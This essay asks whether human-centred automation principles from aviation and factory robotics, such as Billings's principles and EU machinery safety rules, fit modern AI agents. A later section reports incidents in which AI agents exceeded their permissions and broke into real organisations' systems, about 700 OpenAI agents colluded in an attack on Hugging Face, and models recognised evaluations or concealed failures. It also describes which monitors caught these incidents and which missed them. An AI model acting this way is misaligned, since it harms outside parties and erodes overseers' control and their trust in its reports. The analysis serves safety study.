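# Whether human-centred design principles for automation apply to modern AI systems

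## The principles, where they came from and what it means to apply them

Automation means using a machine to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Human-centred automation is designed to work with human operators, who run or supervise the machine and are responsible for the result. Twentieth-century engineers developed design principles for such machines, mainly in factories and aircraft. They held that a machine should be safe, serve many purposes chosen by its users, and stay under human control. AI systems now write software, answer questions and do office work, and it is unclear how far principles developed for autopilots and robot arms apply to them.

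The airline autopilot is an example of the older arrangement. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires manufacturers to put a quick-disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel. They must also show the pilots which mode the autopilot is in and which modes it is set to enter next, and they can't rely on the position of a switch to do this. The autopilot must not create a hazard if a pilot simply pushes against the controls. When it disconnects, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning unlike any other in the cockpit.

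A programmer using an AI agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until the job seems done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 such sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each request set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The percentages are rough because a language model read the transcripts and classified who made each decision.

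Like the pilot, the programmer can stop the machine. Anthropic tells users that they can interrupt the agent at any point and redirect it. The two cases differ in how much anyone knows beforehand. Engineers wrote down what the autopilot does in each mode the pilot can select before the aircraft carried passengers. When the programmer states a goal, nobody has written down the ten or hundred actions the agent will then take. Do principles made for the pilot's machine still apply to the programmer's?

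### Three principles from three branches of engineering

No known text presents safety, general-purpose use and human control as a set. Each developed in a separate branch of engineering, where people had different concerns.

The principle of safety comes from machine safety engineering, which starts with a product's intended use, meaning the tasks and conditions for which its maker designs it and assesses its hazards. Designers look for ways the machine could hurt someone during that use, then change the design or add a guard. The autopilot rule takes the same approach. It forbids hazardous loads on the airplane and hazardous deviations in its flight path under any condition of flight "appropriate to its use", whether or not something has malfunctioned. Without that limit on use, engineers could never finish listing the conditions to check. The same clause also assumes that the pilot will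 begin corrective action within a reasonable time, so even this safety rule depends on a person paying attention.

*Programmed article transfer*, George Devol's patent for a programmable robot arm, is a clear early statement of the wish for machines that serve many purposes. Devol described manufacturers as having two poor options. Workers could switch to a new job at once, but they had to be paid. Machines driven by cams, the shaped rotating parts that push a mechanism through a fixed motion, ran by themselves but cost so much to design that only large-volume jobs justified them. Devol proposed recording the motions as codes on a magnetic drum. As the arm moved, a sensor travelled along a row of position codes, and the arm stopped when the code under the sensor matched the code on the drum. The owner could give the machine a new job by recording a new sequence.

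Devol called this a "more or less general purpose machine" and acknowledged that looms, knitting machines and automatic machine tools had used programs before it. According to The Henry Ford museum's *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*, the patent dates from June 1961, and the resulting robot, the Unimate, was first installed at a General Motors plant that same year. The arm was "general purpose" only in the sense that it could do many jobs, one at a time, after a person had laid out every movement of each.

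The design principle of human control owes most to aviation human factors, the study of how crews and cockpit equipment work together. Aircraft automation is older than powered flight. Hiram Maxim patented a stabilising device in 1891 (Gawron, 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). A century later, an airliner could contain well over a hundred computers, and crews of two flew aircraft that had once needed three or more people. Charles Billings reviewed this history in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), a report for the US space agency NASA. Billings did not think automation had made flying less safe. Accident rates had held level or fallen, and crashes of sound aircraft into terrain had dropped sharply after automatic ground-proximity warnings were introduced in 1975.

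Billings worried about a newer kind of accident, in which crew and automation failed together. Before a Northwest takeoff at Detroit and a Delta takeoff at Dallas, the crews apparently skipped the check that their aircraft was correctly configured, and the automatic device that should have caught the omission gave no warning. Manufacturers had installed such devices as a second line of defence, but after years of dependable service they had in practice become the first. The US airlines' trade association had also complained that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks to give the machine and which to give the pilot, and Billings set out to supply one.

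Outside aviation, the engineers Mike Cooley and Howard Rosenbrock argued in Britain about which factory tasks should stay with skilled workers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, philosophers in the dominant tradition treated technology as a black box and studied its effects on society, morality or freedom. Gilbert Simondon belongs to a much smaller group whose philosophy grew out of engineering. His term "open machine" describes a machine that can take in outside information and that people can adjust, repair and extend.

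### Billings's principles and how they hang together

Billings started from the law, which makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency demands. Billings took as an axiom that the human operator bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, and concluded that the operator must be in command, since someone who has to answer for an operation needs the authority to direct it.

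There is also an engineering reason. Automation fails, and digital equipment fails in ways nobody predicted, so a person has to detect the failure, correct its effects and keep the flight going until the equipment recovers. Designers must therefore never let automation put the airplane into a condition the crew could not handle if the automation failed.

To command effectively, the operator must be involved. A commander needs an active role, whether flying the airplane or managing the people and machines that fly it. Billings attributed some mishaps at least partly to crews who had become too detached from the details. An example is the China Airlines 747 mishap near San Francisco, one of the cases in which automation reached its limits and either gave no warning or gave one that the crew missed. His remedy was to require pilots to perform meaningful tasks throughout the flight, without overloading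 them with detail.

The operator must be informed to be involved. Billings wrote that without information about the flight, decisions approach randomness, and that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little. The way information is presented matters as much as the amount. Five months after the report appeared, an Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Strasbourg. Its crew had selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of the correct descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and Gawron notes that the two settings look very similar on the display.

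Pilots also need to know about the automation itself, so they must be able to monitor it. They have the same reason to watch a machine that shares their work as they do to watch a colleague for signs of fatigue or illness. Airliners of the time made this difficult. Two or three computers typically performed each critical function in parallel and compared their results, but the pilot was alerted only when they disagreed or failed badly enough to disrupt the function. The pilot then usually had to take over, often without having been able to follow what the system was doing.

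A pilot monitoring an automated system recognises a fault by comparing what the system is doing with a mental model of what it normally does, so the system must be predictable. Billings meant that the pilot should know the whole range of allowable behaviour as well as the usual behaviour, and should treat anything outside that range as a malfunction. This was also a reason to keep the systems simple.

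Each principle so far nearly follows from the ones before it. The next, that the automated systems must also be able to monitor the human operator, needs the further premise that people fail unpredictably too. On at least two occasions, a crew had shut the fuel valves to both engines of a twin-engine airliner. Doing this in the air is almost certainly a mistake, and a computer could ask the crew to confirm the action before carrying it out. Software could also catch the error of entering a waypoint at a west longitude between two at east longitudes.

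A monitor, whether human or machine, has to tell an error from a choice. A pilot who has decided to do nothing looks the same as one who has forgotten to act. The last principle is therefore that each element of the system must know the others' intent. Pilots share theirs by filing a flight plan with air traffic control and entering one in the flight computer, and controllers share theirs by replying with a clearance. This exchange tends to break down when something goes wrong. In one study that Billings cited, handling an in-flight emergency led to a second problem in about a third of cases. Billings thought shared intent would have prevented some of these second problems, but admitted that the data could not prove it.

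The whole list calls for the same caution. It is based on accident and incident reports and 35 years of working with pilots, controllers and manufacturers, and Billings offered no experiment comparing crews who flew with the principles and crews who flew without them. Billings also acknowledged that many elements are arguable. The derivation holds only where a responsible human is present, and Billings's definition of the concept excluded fully autonomous systems. Five years later, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) linked the accumulated incidents to automation that was too complex, autonomous, opaque or tightly coupled (one part's action setting off another's), or that gave operators too little feedback. Most of these problems are also familiar to people who have watched AI agents work.

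### What is different about AI systems

A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by hand. It usually consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the program produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the program has picked up patterns that no programmer put there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of image recognition, where early layers detect edges and later ones combine these into objects such as faces.

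A technician could read the codes on the drum in Devol's robot and state where the arm would go next, but an engineer can print out every weight in a trained model and still be unable to tell from them what it will do with a new input. Because the system's behaviour is learned rather than specified, there is no written description of correct behaviour for the pilot's internal model to copy, and people find out what the system does largely by trying it.

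A large language model is a machine learning system that can do many different tasks when asked in ordinary language. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, typically to predict what comes next, and then refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The same model can summarise a contract, translate a letter or write a program without anyone re-engineering it between tasks. Its range of tasks is more open than that of Devol's robot, because the user only has to ask, whereas the robot's owner had to record every motion a new job required. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such models show abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated, and that those abilities do not work reliably.

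An AI agent is a system built on such a model that takes many steps and uses software tools to reach a goal. The surrounding software gives the model access to files, a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a cycle. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. The result of each action shapes the next. If a test fails, for example, the agent may open a file that neither it nor the user had previously considered.

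Agents choose their own intermediate steps, which is probably their sharpest break with cockpit automation. In 2000, Vakil and Hansman counted the independent paths through the automation of four Boeing models, a standard measure of software complexity. According to Gawron, mode changes scored extremely high, and pilots also reported trouble with them. The automation was hard to follow, but its paths could be counted. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the possible sequences of an agent's actions and failures, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing before release cannot cover every sequence, so these researchers want a person to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

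The contrast is not absolute. Fully specified automation also surprised its operators, often enough for Billings to study the problem. The MD-11, a new airliner in 1991, already had automation designed to infer what its pilots intended in certain phases of flight and adjust the aircraft accordingly. Developers can also restrict which tools an agent can use and which actions need permission, so that specified limits surround its learned behaviour. The gap is still large, because an agent may have no written description of correct behaviour like the one a misbehaving autopilot has departed from. Whether an agent's unexpected step is a fault or a clever solution can then be a matter of judgement.

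### Three senses of "apply"

People who ask whether an old principle applies to AI may be asking whether its assumption about the machine still holds, whether designers can meet it in practice, or whether they should meet it given the drawbacks. The answers to these questions differ more often than one might expect.

Billings's demand for predictability assumes that the machine has a normal behaviour that an operator can learn, which is doubtful for an agent on an open-ended task. Designers might still meet much of the demand by confining the agent to a few tools and a narrow job. Whether they should is a separate question, because confining the agent removes much of what makes it useful.

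Staying closely involved also seems to make it harder for users to delegate large amounts of work. In the coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, the agent took about eight actions per request when the user kept over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions. This is a correlation, and users may keep more control when the work is delicate.

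A principle can still apply when an assumption behind it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that human supervision matters more because nobody can list an agent's failures in advance, and that developers should give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities.

Researchers writing new principles for agents have arrived at ones similar to the 1991 principles for cockpit automation. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from the view that earlier guidelines for AI software, written for bounded tasks such as search and recommendation, do not fully cover agents. They drew 14 principles from a review of 106 papers. These include letting users override the agent at any point, making its intentions visible, and keeping its behaviour consistent, because, they argue, people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones.

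The agreement is some evidence that these principles depend more on facts about people, which have not changed, than on facts about autopilots. It is weaker evidence that anyone can satisfy them with current agents. The largest specific fields in the review were negotiation, education and health, and many of the studies concerned conversational characters or virtual teammates. Few of those situations resemble that of a programmer whose agent has just run a hundred commands.

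The table lists what each principle assumes about the machine. Except in Billings's account of predictability, these assumptions are mostly implicit in the older work, because the machines of the time satisfied them well enough that nobody had to state them.

| Principle | What it assumes about the machine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Its intended use is narrow enough for the maker to work through the hazards |
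| General-purpose use | People can give it new tasks, and someone lays out the steps of each task before it runs |
| Operator in command | A person can override or stop it, and can then manage without it |
| Operator involved | It works at a pace that leaves a person something useful to do |
| Operator informed | A person can take in a display of its state |
| Operator able to monitor it | Its reports about its own working are accurate and arrive in time |
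| Predictable automation | It has a normal behaviour that a person can learn, and a departure from it signals a fault |
| Automation able to monitor the operator | It can recognise a likely human error |
| Shared knowledge of intent | It has a definite aim at any moment, and people and machine can convey their aims to each other |

The last two principles in the table may be at least partly easier to satisfy with AI than they were in 1991, because a user can tell a language model the purpose of a job in plain words, and the model can flag an instruction that does not fit that purpose. The monitoring principle looks harder to satisfy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents gave misleading accounts of their reasoning or produced reports that concealed failures. Cockpit mode displays do not have this problem in the same form.

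The rows also conflict with one another. Safety requires limits on what a system is used for, while a general-purpose system is meant to have as few of those limits as possible. Devol's robot avoided this conflict because its owner recorded a new program for each job, and someone could check that program before the arm moved. A language model's user changes the job by typing a sentence, and there is no built-in step for checking the change before the model acts on it.

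## Safety: designing out hazards, limiting the machine and stopping it

Engineers who make machines safe deal with hazards in a fixed order. They remove a hazard by design if they can. If they can't, they put a barrier or a protective device between the hazard and people nearby, then warn users about whatever risk is left. The international standard ISO 12100 sets out this order for machinery in general, and European law makes it compulsory. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive.

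A manufacturer has to know what the hazards are before it can follow that order. Under the regulation, a hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health, and a risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. The manufacturer first sets the limits of the machine, which cover its intended use and any misuse that predictable human behaviour could lead to, such as standing on a flat top at the height of a step. Within those limits, the manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates each risk, decides which ones need reducing and reduces them. This usually takes more than one pass, because a new guard can create a place to trap a hand.

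The order of preference reflects how much each measure depends on people's behaviour. A rounded edge can't cut anyone, however tired or careless they are. A guard works as long as nobody takes it off. A warning works only if someone reads it and remembers it at the right moment, so a manufacturer may not print a warning in place of a guard it could have built.

### A robot arm in a factory

Suppose an engineer is designing a cell in which a robot arm lifts metal castings off a conveyor and stacks them on pallets, and a worker takes the full pallets away. The arm could hit the worker or crush them against a post. The gripper could drop a casting. The arm could start up while someone is inside the cell clearing a jam, or a software error could send it off its usual path.

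Designing out hazards comes first. The engineer can choose a smaller arm that hits less hard, move the post so that a person fits between it and the arm's furthest reach, and put the pallet exchange where the worker has no reason to come near. Mechanical stops on the joints can keep the arm out of part of the cell. None of these measures depends on the software working properly.

The arm still has to swing heavy castings, so the engineer puts a fence around it, with a gate that stops the arm when opened. At the gap where the pallets leave, a light curtain (a row of beams) stops the arm when someone breaks a beam. The curtain must be far enough away that the arm stops before the person reaches it. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the arm takes half a second to stop, the person walks 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres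 from the nearest point the arm can reach, plus an allowance for how far a hand gets through the beams before the sensor reacts. The calculation works because engineers can measure how long the arm takes to stop.

Sometimes a technician has to work inside the fence with the power on, for instance to teach the arm a new path. The regulation allows this only if a mode selector disables every other mode and the hazardous motion continues only while the technician keeps operating a control. Robot makers usually provide a hand-held switch that stops the arm if the technician lets go or clenches it in panic, and they limit the speed to 250 millimetres per second. The instructions then cover the remaining risks.

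The engineer also has to decide what happens when something breaks. A fail-safe machine goes into a harmless state when it fails. In a robot's joints, springs typically apply the brakes unless an electric current holds them off, so a power cut locks the arm in place. Under the regulation, losing power or a network connection must not start any machine, make it drop what it is holding or block a stop command already given. Standing still is nearly always safe for a robot arm, but an airliner in flight has no equivalent safe state, which is one reason Billings wanted crews who could manage without the automation.

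Finally, the emergency stop must be easy to see and quick to reach, and must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one. When machines work together, the stop must also halt any connected equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. The regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other measures. People use them after those measures have failed, and need time to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

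### Asimov's tools and Leveson's systems

The best-known statement of machine safety comes from a 1942 story in which Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov thought of this as ordinary engineering. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards "as any other machine should". In later writings, including a November 1981 guest editorial in the magazine *COMPUTE!* noted by the columnist David Thornburg, he said he deserved no praise for the laws because they applied to every tool people use.

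The Daily Omnivore's *Three Laws of Robotics* (2012) summarises Asimov's version of the laws for tools. A tool must be safe to use, which is why hammers have handles. It must do its job efficiently unless that would harm the user. It must stay intact unless safety or the job itself requires its destruction.

The comparison is a good one for the order of priorities, but a hammer's handle protects the hand because a designer put it there, whereas Asimov's robots have to recognise a human being, predict what would cause harm and rank conflicting orders themselves. The stories are mostly about how this goes wrong. Clarke, in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, points out that the laws were inconsistent and ambiguous enough to supply the conflicts for many plots. AI developers now use both approaches. They train models to refuse harmful requests, which depends on the model recognising harm, and they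 restrict what the model can reach, whether or not it recognises harm.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, rather than to any single component. A reliable component, one that always does what its specification says, can still help cause an accident. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the surface. The engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, and the software did what they had specified, but they had overlooked how the two would interact. Leveson wants investigators to ask which part broke, and also which controls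 should have kept the system within safe limits and why those controls were inadequate.

Research on AI agents takes a similar position. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent as a configured system S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, and H is the harness, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions. E is the environment it acts on, and U is the person or institution that delegates the work. Changing any of these changes the hazards, even if the model stays the same. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that a group of individually safe agents may still be unsafe, because agents that each pass their own tests can reinforce one another's errors when they work together.

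### Listing and removing an agent's hazards

Suppose a retailer gives an AI agent access to its customer mailbox, order database and refund system, and asks it to resolve complaints. The retailer's engineers can start listing hazards in the usual way. The agent might refund the wrong person, reveal someone's address, or follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an email. The list is worth making, but the engineers can't complete it as they could for the robot arm, which has a fixed reach and a recorded set of motions. The agent works out its own steps in response to text that anyone can send it. The problem is worse with general-purpose models, whose makers don't know which jobs their customers will choose.

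An AI system with a narrow job can still behave unexpectedly when its surroundings change. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first version lost money. Months later, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then installed at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Its intended use was the same in both places, but the newspaper's staff treated the shop differently.

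Hazards are also harder to design out of an AI system than out of a robot. An engineer can calculate from the drawings how hard a robot arm could hit someone, but nobody can predict from a model's weights how it will handle an unfamiliar email. Training can make a bad action rarer, but it doesn't rule the action out the way shortening the arm rules out hitting someone two metres away.

Limiting an AI agent's permissions is the closest equivalent to the shorter arm. If the refund software refuses any payment above $50, the agent can't pay out $5,000, no matter what it reads or how it reasons. The limit is in ordinary software that engineers can inspect. Zhu and Cai make the same point about laboratories. They argue that a system that runs only pre-approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted network access.

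Permissions have to cover combinations of actions, though. A thousand refunds of $50 come to $50,000, so the retailer also needs a daily limit on total refunds. Permissions also do little about hazards that are part of the job. An agent that answers customers about their orders needs to read addresses and send messages, and with those two permissions it can send an address to the wrong person. The retailer could remove either permission, but then the agent couldn't do much of the work.

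### What testing can show

Engineers can't inspect the agent's future behaviour, so they test it many times and count the failures. Even if they find none, the tests can establish only a limited amount about how the agent will behave.

Suppose that the agent fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

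(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials aren't enough to show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

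A failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If the engineers tested single actions, a rate of one in a thousand understates the risk of longer jobs, and some requests to a coding agent set off more than a hundred actions. If each action has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a job of 100 actions has about a 9.5% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999^100).

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that real use resembles them, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. Engineers learn much less from 3,000 variations on the same ten situations than from 3,000 separate situations. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can share a weakness and fail on the same input, so failures in use may also cluster. A fraudster who finds wording that works on the retailer's agent can send it a thousand times. The office shop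 shows how much an agent's surroundings can matter. Models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation.

Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, in which an organisation starts with simulations and gradually exposes the agent to situations where mistakes would be more serious. The retailer might first have the agent draft replies that nobody sends, then let it handle a few small refunds. This makes testing more like real use, but it still covers too few cases to reveal most rare failures, which will mostly appear after the agent is deployed at scale.

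### When the guards failed

As a safeguard, developers usually test an agent in a computing environment isolated from outside systems. In 2026 this safeguard failed at two leading AI companies.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is standard for such exercises. Once the isolation had failed, little except the models' own judgement could keep them out of other people's computers.

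That judgement was poor. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints, it still went ahead, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Much as in an Asimov plot, a rule against harming outsiders does little good if the machine concludes that there are no outsiders.

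The misconfiguration also shows that a failed software guard can be harder to notice than a missing physical one. Under the European Union's machinery rules, a fixed guard should, where possible, not stay in place without its fixings. If a worker forgets the bolts, the panel falls off and everyone can see that it is missing. A wrongly configured network connection gives no such sign, and Anthropic found the first three incidents only when it searched about 141,000 records of test runs that might have had internet access.

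In those records, the three incidents took up six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of including at least one such run. This estimate is rough, because four of the six runs were repeats of a single exercise and the search may have missed other such runs. But it fits Anthropic's admission that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

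Correct configuration would probably have prevented these four incidents, as Anthropic believes, but it wouldn't have prevented all of that summer's cases. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

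The larger failure was at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep its test agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Assessing each agent's risk separately would have missed much of this, because the agents achieved things together that they could not have managed alone. Leveson's approach fits the case well, since the investigators found no single broken part that explains it. Impossible tasks, unusually persistent agents and failed barriers between the agents all contributed.

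Anthropic ran its newer defences on the records of its three main incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the results probably somewhat overstate how well the defences work.

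Training has also helped somewhat. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. A machine builder would still keep the safety fence at a 30% failure rate. Anthropic similarly wants several layers of defence, including secure isolation and a model that behaves well when isolation fails.

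### Stopping an agent

Stopping an agent in time is harder than giving it a stop button, which most products already have. The retailer can do a version of the light-curtain calculation. If its agent acts every five seconds and a supervisor checks on it once an hour, the agent can take 720 actions between checks. For the robot arm, engineers measured the delay in fractions of a second. OpenAI could at any time have shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company didn't learn of the break-in until about a week after it happened. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

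Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the OpenAI case supports this warning. An automatic stop removes some of the delay. The retailer's software could halt the agent after ten refunds in an hour, as a light curtain halts the arm without anyone pressing a button. This works for problems that the engineers have thought to measure.

Stopping is also less effective for an agent than for an arm. The danger from an arm's motion ends when the arm stops, but stopping the retailer's agent doesn't reverse the refunds it has sent or the emails customers have read. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model had downloaded user data and deleted records belonging to a real company, and no stop command could undo that. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If it has cancelled a customer's old order but hasn't yet placed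 the new one, the customer is left without an order.

So engineers need to decide what a safe state would be for each job. This is easiest in programming, because version-control software keeps earlier copies of files that programmers can restore. The retailer could hold refunds for an hour before sending the money, which would slow the service but leave time to cancel them. If nobody can reverse or delay an action, the remaining option is to have someone approve it beforehand.

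The agent may also need a way to stop. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Giving a model a working exit takes little work, so it seems odd to leave one out. But an exit doesn't replace outside control. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but in most reruns from the same point it continued.

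### Arguing that the whole is safe

Testing, isolation and permissions each address some of the risks, and someone has to judge whether together they address enough of them. Other industries use a safety case for this, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

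Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed the same method for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even without those controls. The first argument weakens as models become more capable, so developers of the strongest models will have to rely more on the other two.

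By writing out the argument, the retailer would see which claims are well supported. The claim "The agent cannot refund more than $2,000 a day" rests on a limit in the payment software, which an engineer can check. But "The agent will not reveal a customer's address to a stranger" depends on how the model behaves, and the evidence is a set of tests with all the weaknesses described above. Zhu and Cai similarly suggest widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence of limited authority, failure detection, safe recovery and workable human control.

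A safety case is only as good as the people who write and check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to assume the same about their own products, so an outside reviewer with full access to the evidence would be valuable.

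### What European law asks of machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation tries to fit machine learning into the traditional order, using the term "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale and are part of an intended evolution. The control system must not let such a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also give operators comprehensible information about what it is going to do and why.

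This approach makes sense for a robot arm that uses a learned vision system to find castings. Engineers can limit the arm's behaviour without understanding the learned part, because the fence, the joint stops and the speed limit still work even if the vision system makes mistakes that nobody predicted. The approach requires a defined task and a defined space, and the retailer's agent has neither in the same sense.

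The rules are stricter when the learned part is itself the safeguard, as when a camera system decides whether a person is too close to the arm. The safety limit then depends on what the system has learned. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an independent body to assess safety components of this kind that rely on self-evolving behaviour. The regulation's definitions don't cover the term "self-evolving", which leaves some doubt about whether the requirement applies to the many systems that are trained before installation and don't change afterwards.

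In July 2026 the European Union changed how the AI Act, its general law on AI, applies to machinery. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from the list of products to which the Act's requirements for high-risk AI would have applied directly, alongside the machinery rules, to a list to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The European Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, the Machinery Regulation's provisions on self-evolving behaviour will have to serve as the main rules for AI in machinery.

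None of this applies to the retailer's agent. The regulation defines machinery as an assembly with at least one moving part, and it covers software mainly when it performs a safety function for such a machine. The AI Act does cover agents, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those tied to certain regulated products or intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that handles complaints about late parcels is probably not a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act rests on the assumption that a system's limits are clear at the start and its risks stay fairly stable. Machine safety engineers make the same assumption when they list the hazards of a robot arm.

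## General-purpose use: machines that serve many ends

A manufacturer that sets a machine's limits also determines much of what buyers can do with it. Factory engineers have long faced this as a choice between two kinds of machine. A special-purpose machine is built to make one product, so it runs fast, but it is nearly useless once the product changes. A general-purpose machine can take new instructions and switch to another job, but it usually works more slowly.

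Cam-driven machines are fast because they don't have to sense where their parts are. The shape of a cam fixes both the path and the timing of a movement, and one turning shaft can keep a dozen cams in step. George Devol's programmable arm, by contrast, had to read position codes as it travelled. In the patent application of December 1954, Devol warned that overshooting the target could be disastrous in some jobs, and that an arm that had to stop dead on the right code would ordinarily have to move extremely slowly. Devol's arm therefore travelled fast and slowed down shortly before its stopping point. The drawbacks of being able to change the arm's job included extra sensors, control gear and a moment lost on every cycle.

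In return, one arm could handle varied work. Devol gave the example of a warehouse where the arm moved cartons from pallets to a conveyor belt. Its magnetic drum stored the motions for unloading each pallet, and staff entered new quantities for each order. Manufacturers also benefited, since they could mass-produce identical arms and leave buyers to find uses for them.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how many items a factory makes and how varied they are. Suppose a cam machine costs $90,000 and packs a carton for 2 cents, while a programmable arm costs $30,000 and packs one for 5 cents. For a single product, the cam machine becomes cheaper after 60,000/0.03 = 2 million cartons. A factory with five products needs five cam machines but perhaps only one arm, which raises the break-even point to 420,000/0.15 = 2.8 million cartons of each product, ignoring the time needed to record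 each new job.

Large language models take the same trade-off much further. Developers pay an enormous amount to train a model once, and users can then give it a new task by writing a sentence. A small program that only sorts spam is far cheaper to run per message, but somebody has to build it. Nobody would build a separate program for most of the odd jobs that people bring to a chatbot, such as putting a landlord's letter into plain English.

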